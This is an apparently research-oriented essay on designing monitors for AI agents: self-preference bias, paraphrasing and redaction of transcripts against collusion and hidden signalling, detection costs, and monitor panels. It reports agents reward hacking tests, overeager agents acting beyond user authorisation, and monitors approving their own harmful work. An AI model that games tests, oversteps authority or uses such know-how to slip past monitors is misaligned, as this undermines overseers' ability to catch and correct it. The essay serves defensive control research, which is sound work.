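There is a simpler explanation for a judge that prefers its own wrong answer. If a model got a question wrong, it probably finds the question hard, and it may be bad at judging anybody's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge again. Their measure of self-preference is the difference

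$$\Delta s = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

where *s* is the probability that the judge prefers that answer to the same better one. A judge that is only confused will score about zero.

Across 37,448 comparisons from reruns of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference went beyond this control. One of the four was Mahbub and Feng's study, which Roytburg and colleagues reran with three judges. Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30.0% chance of winning, but gave other models' wrong answers a chance 6.5 points higher. Llama-3.1-8B also favoured other models' wrong answers, by 7.6 points. Only Llama-4-Scout favoured its own, by 6.5 points out of an apparent 35.3.

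This makes the table above harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B gained more from the synonym swap than any other judge, but in the rerun it showed no self-preference for the swap to remove, so its gain probably came from something else.

Larger models tended to keep more of the bias. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points. The rerun of Mahbub and Feng's experiment left out DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4-Maverick as judges, so it provides little evidence about the strong judges whose self-preference had looked most worrying. Strong judges matter most here because developers tend to want their strongest model as a monitor. Together, the two studies suggest to me that small monitors have little authorship bias for paraphrasing to fix, and that large ones may have some.

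### Agreement survives a change of style

When Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style, judges became better at picking out their own answer and preferred it more often when it was wrong. Mahbub and Feng had expected this fuller disguise to work better than two synonyms. With no difference in style to go on, the judges seem to have relied on which answer they agreed with.

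Style still had some effect. In a further test, the researchers paired the rival's right answer with an explanation that the judge had written. The three larger judges became more willing to choose that answer, but the smaller judges did not.

For a same-model monitor, agreement is probably the harder problem. A copy of the working agent is likely to share its view of whether an action was acceptable, and paraphrasing doesn't change that view. Paraphrasing also wouldn't remove the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, because it comes from a conversation that presents the action as the model's own. Two copies that coordinate tacitly, by reasoning alike, wouldn't need a cue in the wording either. Mahbub and Feng warn that a same-model monitor may miss cases of cheating, and one of their recommendations is to keep a model from judging its own output, which doesn't require paraphrasing.

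### What does a detector lose when the wording changes?

Software that tries to tell AI-written text from human writing gives a cleaner measure of how paraphrasing affects authorship cues, because it relies on those cues alone. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) made five paraphrases each of 100 human-written and 100 machine-written documents. They scored the results with Fast-DetectGPT, which estimates how much a text's probability under a language model would fall if a few of its words changed.

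The AUROC was 0.95 when scoring the originals and 0.81 when scoring the paraphrases. When the machine-written documents had already been paraphrased once before the test, it fell from 0.96 to 0.77.

If the developer wants to keep a monitor from knowing who wrote the text, 0.81 is a disappointing result, because the detector kept about two thirds of its lead over guessing (0.31 out of 0.45). A cruder detector, which looks only at how probable the words are, fell from 0.86 to 0.63 and kept about a third of its lead. A same-model monitor might be more or less sensitive to its own style than these detectors, which rely on older and smaller models. Shill and Nandi tested whether detectors can tell human from machine writing, not whether a model recognises its own.

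If the monitor needs something in the original wording to do its job, the same 0.14 is a loss of evidence. That is probably near the upper end of what to expect for ordinary prose, because most signs of harm lie in a text's meaning, which a good paraphrase keeps.

Paraphrasing also shifts detector scores, which can make existing thresholds unreliable. In Shill and Nandi's test, average scores fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for machine-written text and from −0.24 to −1.68 for human text. A threshold halfway between the original averages, at about 2.2, would be well above both new averages and flag very little. Paraphrasing can also make detectors flag more human text. In a separate test, the researchers set thresholds to flag 1% of untouched human documents and then paraphrased the documents. One version of Fast-DetectGPT then flagged 20% of them, and another detector, Binoculars, 14%.

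A developer who adds or replaces a paraphraser therefore has to reset the monitor's threshold using paraphrased text. The developer can run the existing labelled cases through the paraphraser and keep their labels, because paraphrasing doesn't change whether an action was harmless.

### Rewriting code is riskier than rewriting prose

Much of what a working agent produces is code, and the evidence suggests that paraphrasing code causes larger losses. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) rewrote real programs that contained a known security flaw. The rewritten programs still passed the projects' own tests, and the researchers confirmed that the flaw remained. AI agents then searched the programs for the flaw.

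OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, found the flaw in 63.3% of attempts on the original code. Its success rate fell to 49.7% with the standard rewrites that earlier researchers used to test code models, and to 36.8% with rewrites modelled on changes developers make in ordinary work. Across six pairings of a model with agent software, the developer-style rewrites cut the average success rate from 32.8% to 20.4%.

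These drops may be somewhat too large because, to save money, Zhu and colleagues chose programs in which GPT-5.6 Sol had already found the flaw in the original version, which favours the originals. Searching a whole program for a hidden flaw is also harder than recognising a destructive command, but a monitor would have to do something similar if a working agent slipped a flaw into its code.

Mahbub and Feng got the opposite result on a smaller scale. They restyled short solutions to programming exercises, checked that the code's output was unchanged, and asked two Llama models to choose between their own wrong solution and another model's correct one. Accuracy rose or stayed the same in every comparison. When the correct solution came from GPT-4o, for example, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 39% to 50% and Llama-3.1-70B's stayed at 37%. Some of the other comparisons seem to involve only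 a handful of cases.

The two studies don't really conflict. Restyling can help when a judge favours code it recognises and the code is short enough that nothing gets lost. In a large program, the monitor has to follow data from one function to another, and rearranging the code can mislead it. A sensible compromise would be to paraphrase the agent's explanations and give the monitor the code and commands exactly as the agent wrote them. This avoids most of the loss, as well as the risk that a paraphraser changes what a command does by altering one character. But any signal in the code itself would still reach the monitor.

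### What happens when working agents rely on the rewritten text?

The worst published result for paraphrasing comes from ChatDev, a system in which several AI agents build software by exchanging messages. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) report a case study in which ChatDev built five games, ten times each, under three conditions. The agents read each other's messages either unchanged, paraphrased without regard to context, or paraphrased with the context taken into account.

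| Messages between agents | Full pass | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| Paraphrased without context | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Paraphrased with context | 3 | 14 | 33 |

Paraphrasing cut full passes from 30% of runs to 8% and 6%, and roughly doubled failures. Giving the paraphraser the context made no clear difference. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that some capacity for hidden signalling survived, so the developer would have lost this much usefulness and still had incomplete protection.

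With only fifty runs per condition, I would take the direction of this result seriously but not its exact size. If the runs were independent, the fall from 15 passes to 4 would be 22 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 7 to 37. The real uncertainty is wider because there were only five games, and one of them, a painting program, accounts for 7 of the 11 lost passes. The failures are more evenly spread, rising in four of the five games under either kind of paraphrasing. All ten attempts at a poker game failed, up from three.

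Other experiments found no such damage. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document to mislead the agent that reads it. The study had 3,510 trials, including 180 for each pairing of a model and a main defence. To test paraphrasing, Claude Haiku rewrote each document before the agent saw it. Task completion rose for all three working models, from 94.4% to 97.2% for Claude Haiku, from 75.0% to 87.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 72.2% to 78.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

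Every document in those trials contained a planted instruction, however, so some of the improvement is just the defence working. In Pai's breakdown of the failures, Llama failed 45 times without paraphrasing, and 39 of those failures were refusals. With paraphrasing it failed 23 times and never refused, but the number of tasks it attempted and got wrong rose from 6 to 22. Gemini's wrong attempts rose from 19 to 28, while Haiku's fell from 10 to 5. Some of the extra wrong attempts may be tasks that the agent would otherwise have refused. The rewrites may also have lost details the agent needed. The published totals are not detailed enough to separate these explanations.

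Google DeepMind tested paraphrasing on harmless text, which avoids that difficulty. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had two Gemini 1.5 models summarise 1,000 ordinary spam emails under ten different prompts, and an automatic grader scored the summaries (higher is better). With paraphrasing, the average score rose from 0.287 to 0.305 for Flash and from 0.297 to 0.316 for Pro. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.08, and Shi and colleagues describe the change as minimal.

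Summarizing a spam email is an easy test for paraphrasing because the summary needs only the gist. Shi and colleagues expect paraphrasing to do more damage to complicated or detailed prompts, which they say their data might not capture, and they expect a weaker paraphraser to lose more. They also note that a paraphraser may refuse to rewrite text it considers harmful. The monitor would then receive the refusal instead of the text that most needs checking, so the developer should treat a refusal as an alert and pass on the original.

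The number of rewrites probably explains much of the gap between ChatDev and the other two experiments. Pai and Google's researchers each paraphrased one document once. In ChatDev, every message went through the paraphraser, and the agents worked from the paraphrased versions. Suppose each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping everything the next agent needs. A single rewrite then rarely loses anything needed, but the chance that 50 in a row all succeed is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. Building a game also depends more on exact details than summarising an email does.

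### Is it the meaning that suffers, or the familiarity?

Some of the harm to working agents may come from text that looks strange to them. The best evidence is in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, which tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet hid extra reasoning in the way it wrote its chain of thought, for example in a choice between bullets and numbers. The researchers took 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics problems from an early version of the model and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They then trained the underlying model, from before it learned to reason at length, on either the originals or the paraphrases.

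The two trained models scored very close to each other on MATH, a test of competition math problems, so paraphrasing had preserved what made the reasoning useful. On these problems, there was therefore little or no hidden reasoning for paraphrasing to destroy, although the result covers only one early model and one subject.

Paraphrasing worked less well when the researchers cut each chain of thought into pieces and paraphrased the pieces with a slightly different prompt. The style became less consistent and accuracy fell, especially in small models. Weaker quality control may explain part of that fall. In the main experiment, Anthropic discarded the roughly 10% of texts whose length had changed by more than a quarter, but it didn't do this for the pieces.

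Rewriting the model's thoughts while it was still working on a problem was harder to test, because asking the model to break its reasoning into blocks reduced its accuracy by 7% even without paraphrasing. Models can get used to a new style during training, but ChatDev's agents had no such preparation. A developer who has to paraphrase messages between agents might therefore recover some of the lost performance by training the agents on paraphrased messages, though nobody seems to have tried this with ChatDev.

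If the developer is only worried about the working agent signaling to the monitor, it can avoid these losses by paraphrasing only the copy of the messages that the monitor reads. Signals from the monitor to the agent are harder to deal with. If the monitor explains why it blocked an action, the agent needs that explanation to find a safer approach, and paraphrasing it carries the same risk as paraphrasing any other message an agent relies on.

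### What does a rewrite cost in tokens?

A full paraphrase uses more computing power than the check it is meant to protect, because writing tokens costs more than reading them. Suppose an output token costs *r* times as much as an input token, and the paraphrase is as long as the original. The paraphraser reads the text once and writes it out once, and the monitor then reads the result. If reading the text costs 1, the total is

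$$1 + r + 1 = r + 2$$

With *r* = 5, which is an assumption and varies between providers, a paraphrased check costs seven times as much as a plain one.

The ratio of 7 leaves out the cost of the monitor's own output. If the monitor's reasoning and verdict come to a tenth as many tokens as the text it checks, a plain check costs 1.5 and a paraphrased one 7.5, so the ratio falls to 5. Using a paraphraser that costs a tenth as much per token as the monitor lowers the original ratio further, from 7 to 1.6, though Shi and colleagues' warning about weaker paraphrasers applies. Paraphrasing only the agent's prose lowers the original ratio to 2.2 if prose makes up a fifth of the text.

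Long tasks are relatively cheaper to paraphrase if the monitor rereads the whole history at every step. The paraphraser has to rewrite each step only once, while the monitor reads the early steps again and again. For a task of *k* equal steps, the ratio becomes

$$1 + \frac{2(r+1)}{k+1}$$

With *r* = 5, it is 7 for a single step and about 1.6 for twenty steps. Discounts for rereading stored text would raise it again. Rewriting each step separately may also lower quality, because it resembles the piece-by-piece method that did worse in Anthropic's experiment.

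Paraphrasing can be cheap. Pai puts the extra model call at $0.001 to $0.003 per document, or $10 to $30 for 10,000 documents, though agents' transcripts can be much longer than Pai's test documents. Extra mistakes by the monitor can easily cost more. In the earlier example with 9,900 harmless actions, a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 6% would add more than eight hours of human review.

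## What does hiding information from the monitor cost?

Unlike a good paraphrase, redaction removes some of the meaning of what the monitor reads. How much this weakens monitoring depends on what the developer removes and whether an honest monitor could reach the same verdict without it.

### What does each kind of information tell an honest monitor?

When the coding agent proposes to cancel a job by its number, the command shows the monitor what will happen, and the user's request shows what the user wanted. The results of the agent's earlier commands show where the job number came from. The agent's explanation of how it read the request may reveal a misunderstanding, or may just be persuasive. Its chain of thought may contain a doubt or a plan that the explanation leaves out.

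The monitor might also see a label showing which model did the work, which can help if it checks several models. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to pass automated tests without properly doing the tasks. Among the runs that passed, 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were cheats, compared with 87% of GPT-5.4's and 52% of Claude Opus 4.6's. A monitor checking all three could use the label to judge how likely a passing run is to be a cheat. But if a monitor only ever checks one model, the label is the same on every case and can't help it tell good cases from bad. Hiding the label then deprives an honest monitor of almost no useful information, and it may reduce the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found.

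Deleting the label doesn't make the work anonymous, though. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to disguise people whom a prompt identified only by their circumstances, such as a finance chief married to someone at a rival firm. A small model judged that 19 of the 20 original prompts identified their subject, compared with 19 after redaction and all 20 after rephrasing, so neither method visibly helped. The test concerned people, but a model's habits could identify it in a similar way, because its choice of commands remains after its name is removed.

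### How much do the agent's own words help?

Terminal Wrench also measures most directly how much worse a monitor does when it cannot see the agent's text. It covers 331 tasks in system administration, machine learning, software engineering and security, each with an automated test of success. The agents cheated by reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. In the most common kind, found in 2,243 transcripts, the agent wrote a program that passed the tests but contained no real logic.

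Bercovich and colleagues collected 3,632 transcripts of successful hacks and 2,352 legitimate ones, from agents that were never told to cheat. GPT-5.4 gave each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It scored the hacks in three versions. The original had all the agent's text, along with its commands and their results. For the sanitised version, a model rewrote the agent's messages to remove explicit mentions of hacking. The stripped version had only the commands and their results.

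| Version of the hacks | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives | Average score of hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Sanitised | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Stripped | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

AUROC fell by only 0.05 from the first version to the last, but the share of missed hacks rose from 18% to 56%. Legitimate transcripts scored 0.18 on average, so even a stripped hack usually looked far more suspicious than a legitimate transcript. However, because some legitimate transcripts scored very high, keeping false alarms to 5% required a threshold above the scores of more than half of the stripped hacks.

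Sanitising is a form of redaction, so the fall from 0.82 to 0.62 is weak evidence of how much ordinary rewording would reduce the monitor's performance. A neutral paraphrase would turn "I'll fake the output" into "I'll fabricate the result", which would leave the confession visible to the monitor.

That first drop also happened because the original transcripts still contained the instruction to hack, as *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) points out. A crude classifier that only counted the words in the first two steps reached an AUROC of about 0.97, as good as GPT-5.4 reading the whole transcript. A real working agent's transcript wouldn't contain such an instruction. Sanitising removed it, but in 34% of the sanitised transcripts the agent still mentioned having received an adversarial assignment. These mentions don't seem to have inflated the score much. When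 Belenky and colleagues dropped those transcripts and reran the judge on 442 of the remaining ones, recall was 0.71, higher than before.

The 38-point fall from original to stripped therefore probably overstates how much the agent's text helps the monitor. The 18-point fall from sanitised to stripped probably understates it, because sanitising had already removed the frankest remarks. With the invented gain of 0.40 from the earlier break-even example, redaction is worthwhile only if the chance of collusion is above 31% for the smaller loss, or 49% for the larger.

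Both figures could also be off because Bercovich and colleagues altered only the hacks, so GPT-5.4 compared stripped hacks with legitimate transcripts that still had all their text. A developer would have to redact every transcript, because nobody knows in advance which runs are harmful. Removing honest agents' explanations would reduce recall further if those explanations lower the suspicion scores of harmless runs, but would improve it if they sometimes raise those scores. A developer can find out with little extra work by stripping the legitimate transcripts as well and scoring them again.

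The loss in detection accuracy also varied with the agent. Stripping lowered AUROC by 0.08 for Gemini's hacks but by only about 0.03 for the other two models' hacks. GPT-5.4's hacks were the easiest to catch in every version, even though the judge was another copy of GPT-5.4. That is mildly reassuring about same-model monitors, but GPT-5.4's hacks may have been more blatant. Bercovich and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the models' exploits.

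Sanitising lowered AUROC most for the hacks that looked most like honest work. The largest drop, 0.04, was for solutions that used a trivially simple method that happened to pass. The next largest, 0.03, was for solutions that followed the literal wording of the task but ignored its purpose. Both kinds can look like an honest attempt that took a shortcut when judged only by their commands.

Evidence from other tasks supports this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested monitors in 24 environments covering sabotage, cheating, bias and flattery. In almost all of them, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Extra reasoning time also helped monitors more when they could see the chain of thought.

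The advantage of letting monitors read the chain of thought may be shrinking. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessors' did, while monitors that read only actions work better on it. If the trend continues, hiding the chain of thought will weaken monitoring less, but only because the chain of thought will be less informative.

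### A cheap detector that depends on the text

Redaction can do far more damage to a monitor that was trained on complete transcripts. Belenky and colleagues trained a small neural network, with about 14 million parameters, to place transcripts of similar behaviour close together, and then fitted a simple classifier on top. The monitor ran on a laptop, and they roughly estimated that checking a transcript cost about a millionth of a dollar in electricity, compared with about a cent for GPT-5.4.

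| What the detector read | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, instruction to hack removed | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Stripped text, same detector | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Stripped text, detector trained on stripped text | 0.76 | 0.23 |

With the explanations removed from the transcripts, the detector caught about one hack in twelve. Part of the drop occurred because it had never seen transcripts without explanations, and training a new detector on stripped transcripts raised recall to 0.23. The remaining gap of 0.60 may not be due entirely to lost evidence. GPT-5.4 reached a recall of 0.44 on stripped hacks, though with a different set of legitimate runs, so the commands and results probably contain clues that the small network was too weak to use.

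The retrained detector mostly relied on commands that searched for the test scripts or for hidden answers. It missed hacks made up of generic steps, such as listing and opening files, which honest agents routinely perform.

Running the redacted detector alongside the full-text one helped little in catching hacks. Of 167 hacks, the full-text detector caught 143 and the redacted one caught 74, only 7 of which the full-text detector had missed. The redacted detector also raised 43 false alarms that the full-text detector did not.

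### A monitor that does better with less

Anthropic found the opposite with the monitor in Claude Code, which reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Before settling on these inputs, Anthropic tested a version that also read the agent's messages and the tool results. It did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic's explanation is that a short transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to influence the monitor's decision.

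Removing even more went too far. A version that read only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. Deleting a folder is harmful or helpful depending on the request, and without the request the monitor has to assume the worst. (Content filters face a similar problem, and some of them now read a question and its answer together.)

Anthropic's error rates for the chosen design are listed below. The 52 overeager actions are real ones that employees had refused or someone later flagged. The first stage gives only a one-word verdict and errs towards blocking.

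| | False-positive rate, real tool calls | Miss rate, real overeager actions | Miss rate, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. Both stages read the same redacted text, so the table doesn't show how redaction affects accuracy. Anthropic published no error rates for the versions with more or less text.

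The 17% is also imprecise. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic used the same cases to compare designs and to tune the first stage, which may make the result look a little better than it would on new cases. Redaction was probably not the main cause of the misses, because in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor misread the user's consent even though it could see the user's messages.

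Anthropic hides tool results from the monitor because they can carry an outsider's malicious instructions, and it accepts that the monitor therefore can't check where a detail such as the job number came from. If a web page tells the agent to send passwords to an unknown address and the agent tries to comply, the monitor can block the command without having read the page, because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent.

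Limiting what the monitor sees causes a further problem when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instructions appear where a user's request normally would, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs an additional check at the moment of delegation, while the monitor can still see what the user asked for, and another when the work comes back.

How well this monitor performs depends heavily on how much the command reveals by itself. In a later study, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked the same commands 89% of the time. The monitor did much worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on 128 requests where the user's aim was clear but the exact target, or the risk, was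 not. It missed 70% of the dangerous actions that it judged and wrongly blocked 32% of the harmless ones. The miss rate rises to 81% when file edits inside the project are included, which Claude Code allows without consulting the monitor.

Ji and colleagues say that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload is so different. They didn't vary what the monitor could read either, so nobody can say how many of those misses redaction caused. Still, one would expect redaction to hurt when requests are ambiguous. When a user asks for a clean-up without saying of what, the answer may be in a file listing that the monitor never sees. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous or the monitor has too little information about the environment.

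OpenAI made a different choice for Codex. Its reviewing agent reads the working agent's visible messages and tool results, and can run read-only checks, but doesn't see the private chain of thought. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Although 90.3% is higher than Anthropic's 83% recall, this doesn't show which input is better, because artificial cases can be easier than real ones and the two companies used different models and rules.

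### Why both results can be right

The two harms leave different evidence. A command that overwrites a project's history looks dangerous whatever the agent writes about it. The remaining question is whether the user agreed to it, and the user's messages are the best evidence of that. A hack in Terminal Wrench may consist entirely of ordinary commands, such as writing a short program and running the tests. The program could be a clumsy attempt or a deliberate fake, depending on the agent's purpose, and what the agent writes is often the clearest sign of that purpose.

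The agents in Terminal Wrench also had little to hide, because they had been instructed to cheat. Bercovich and colleagues classified only 38 of the 3,632 hacks as presenting an exploit as legitimate. An overeager agent, by contrast, usually writes as if it has permission when it doesn't, which can mislead a monitor. An agent that wanted a monitor to pass harmful work would presumably write more like the agents in those 38 hacks than like the rest. Terminal Wrench may therefore overstate what a monitor would lose by ignoring the explanations of an agent that is trying to deceive it.

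Even in Terminal Wrench, the agent's text can mislead the monitor. Belenky and colleagues ran the GPT-5.4 judge on agents that were told to hack but did not earn a reward by hacking. Their median suspicion score was 0.94, compared with 0.05 for agents that were never told to hack. Some of the agents told to hack may have tried and failed, which would justify some suspicion. But others discussed the instruction and then solved the task honestly, and the discussion alone seems to have raised their scores. The main Terminal Wrench results leave these runs out, which makes the agent's text look like better evidence than it is.

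The monitors had different jobs as well. GPT-5.4 read a finished transcript once, while Claude Code's monitor decides before each risky action. Its first stage answers without reasoning, so a long transcript is harder for it to handle. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal honest monitor could never do worse with more text. Anthropic's result therefore reflects the limits of one model. A more capable monitor might reverse it, so developers should repeat the comparison whenever they change the monitor.

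The two studies also hid different things. Terminal Wrench kept the tool results in every version and removed only the agent's words. Anthropic added the words and the tool results back together, so its test can't show which of them did the harm. An experiment that showed or hid each one separately, with the same monitor and both kinds of harmful case, would answer this. It would need only four runs over the labelled transcripts, one for each combination.

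### Can a developer remove only the misleading parts?

Ideally, a developer would delete the agent's persuasion and keep its facts. Research on privacy suggests that such selective redaction loses a lot of useful information. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) breaks 514 emails and essays into 8,053 separate facts. It gives language models a policy, such as keeping investment details confidential, and measures how many of the forbidden facts each model removes and how many of the others it keeps. The models either mask the text, deleting particular words and phrases, or rewrite all of it, once or twice.

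| Model and method | Forbidden facts removed | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, masking | 44.6% | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one rewrite | 59.5% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two rewrites | 68.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, masking | 41.8% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, one rewrite | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, two rewrites | 80.9% | 37.6% |

Of all the models and methods, GPT-5-mini with two rewrites removed the most forbidden facts, but it still left about a fifth of them in place and destroyed most of the rest of the text. Rewriting can also add errors. In a separate check on GPT-4.1, Jeon and colleagues found that 3.4% of the facts in its rewritten texts had no basis in the originals. Such an error might lead a monitor to block a harmless action.

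Agents' transcripts would probably be harder to redact than finished emails, because they arrive one step at a time. When Jeon and colleagues fed texts to GPT-4.1-nano in pieces, the share of forbidden facts it removed fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, because it may only become clear later that a detail matters. Code is also difficult to redact. When Agyemang and colleagues tested the method that replaces names and secrets with placeholders, 15% of the sensitive items in ordinary prose leaked in whole or in part, compared with 59% in proprietary code.

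They also measured how redaction affects a model's answers. A small model answered each prompt with and without redaction, and a judge preferred the answer to the unredacted prompt 75% to 80% of the time. The samples contained only 20 to 50 prompts, and a preference doesn't show how much worse the other answer was. Placeholders made prompts 4% to 12% shorter, so this kind of redaction gives the monitor slightly less to read.

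These percentages don't translate into a monitor's recall. A monitor might need only one fact from an email, so losing 60% of the facts might not matter, but losing that one could ruin its verdict. Claude Code also avoids incomplete removal by deleting whole categories of text. Software can drop every message the agent wrote without understanding any of them. The discouraging benchmark results are most relevant to developers who want a model to pick out misleading sentences.

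The placeholder method of Agyemang and colleagues replaces every occurrence of a name with the same placeholder, so a reader can still tell that two passages concern the same person. If a developer treated job numbers this way, the monitor could see, without reading any tool output, that the job the agent wants to cancel is the one it started earlier.

### Replacing hidden text with trusted facts

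A developer can also make up for redaction by giving the monitor facts that the agent did not write. Anthropic did this after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and found some that got past the monitor. The main remedy was to keep hiding the agent's explanations but give the monitor more information about the agent's surroundings, including whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends anything to it, and whether there is unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could destroy it.

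Across Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement takes engineering work, since someone has to decide which facts matter for each type of command and write the software that looks them up.

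Records from outside the transcript can be more useful than the transcript. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that got full marks for matching customer records. One wrote a program to do the matching, and the other found the hidden answers online and copied them. Their final files did not show the difference. Zheng and colleagues built a system that logs what an agent actually reads, changes and submits, and tested it on runs that people had already examined. The system was 96% accurate at telling whether an agent had used a weakness in its task or had only had the chance to, while a detector that read only the transcript was 36% accurate.

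That test was about cheating on benchmarks, where the developer controls the whole environment and can log everything. An agent working on a customer's machines leaves fewer records that the developer can trust, so the agent's account may be the only evidence of some of its actions.

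## What do additional monitors cost, and how independent are they?

Redaction and trusted records change what a monitor reads. A developer can also change how many monitors check the work and which models they run on. The cheapest option is to have the same model judge the action in a new conversation.

### The same model in a fresh context

A developer who wants a model to check its own work can ask a follow-up question in the same conversation. This is cheap because the model can reuse the stored results of processing that conversation. The developer can instead use a fresh context, in which a new copy of the model sees the work as part of a user's message and has to process everything from the start. If we assume that reusing stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, the reading costs ten times as much in a fresh context as it does for a follow-up question.

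Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to measure how much accuracy the cheaper option loses. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch for a real software bug and rated its correctness, and the project's tests showed whether the patch worked. When the model rated the patch in a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning it had about a 1% chance of ranking a failing patch above a working one. That chance rose to about 8% (AUROC 0.92) when the model rated a patch from its previous turn, and to about 11% (AUROC 0.89) when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

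The models inflated their ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones. If they had raised every rating equally, the developer could have fixed the problem by moving the threshold. In another experiment, planted comments led a model to write insecure code. A monitor was five times as likely to approve the code when judging it as its own preceding work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Swings toward harsher ratings were five to ten times less common.

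There are good reasons to call this leniency rather than collusion. A colluding monitor would act on the knowledge that a copy of itself had done the work. But when Khullar and colleagues only told the monitor that it had written the code, its average rating usually moved by no more than half a point out of ten. The patch's position in the conversation mattered much more. The researchers compare the effect to people defending choices they have already made, and they found it in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. So a monitor's tendency to approve its own harmful work is not decisive evidence that it is scheming.

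Developers could easily miss this problem if they test the monitor on stored examples. When a monitor rated another model's patches in the same two formats, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the follow-up question would look as good as a fresh context. To reveal the problem, the test has to use work that the monitor has just produced. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in a long coding session is unknown.

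Having a copy of the model read the work once more in a fresh context is probably worthwhile even if the developer sees no risk of collusion. But the copy has the same training, so if the model is inclined to pass harmful work, the copy will be too.

### What is a panel worth?

A developer can also have several models check each action. Running *k* similar monitors costs about *k* times as much as running one, but it provides less than *k* times the evidence if the monitors make the same mistakes.

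To see how much less, give each monitor an error score of 1 when it is wrong about a case and 0 when it is right. Suppose each score has variance *v* and any two scores have correlation *r*, so that their covariance is *rv*. The panel's average error then has variance

$$\frac{kv + k(k-1)rv}{k^2} = \frac{v}{k}\,[1+(k-1)r]$$

The average error of *n* fully independent monitors would have variance *v/n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of monitors:

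$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

A panel of *k* monitors is equivalent to *k* independent ones if their average correlation, *r*, is 0, and to only one if *r* is 1. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent monitors, *n*, approaches 1/*r*, so monitors with an average correlation of 0.25 are never equivalent to more than four independent ones. The statistician Leslie Kish developed the formula for surveys. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) derive it for AI judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and warn that it measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

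Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so

$$n = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.18$$

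Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96 independent ones, and a panel of any size with this average correlation could not exceed about 2.6. The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two further sets of sentence pairs, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved. Asking the judges to reason first made them slightly less independent, raising the correlation to 0.456.

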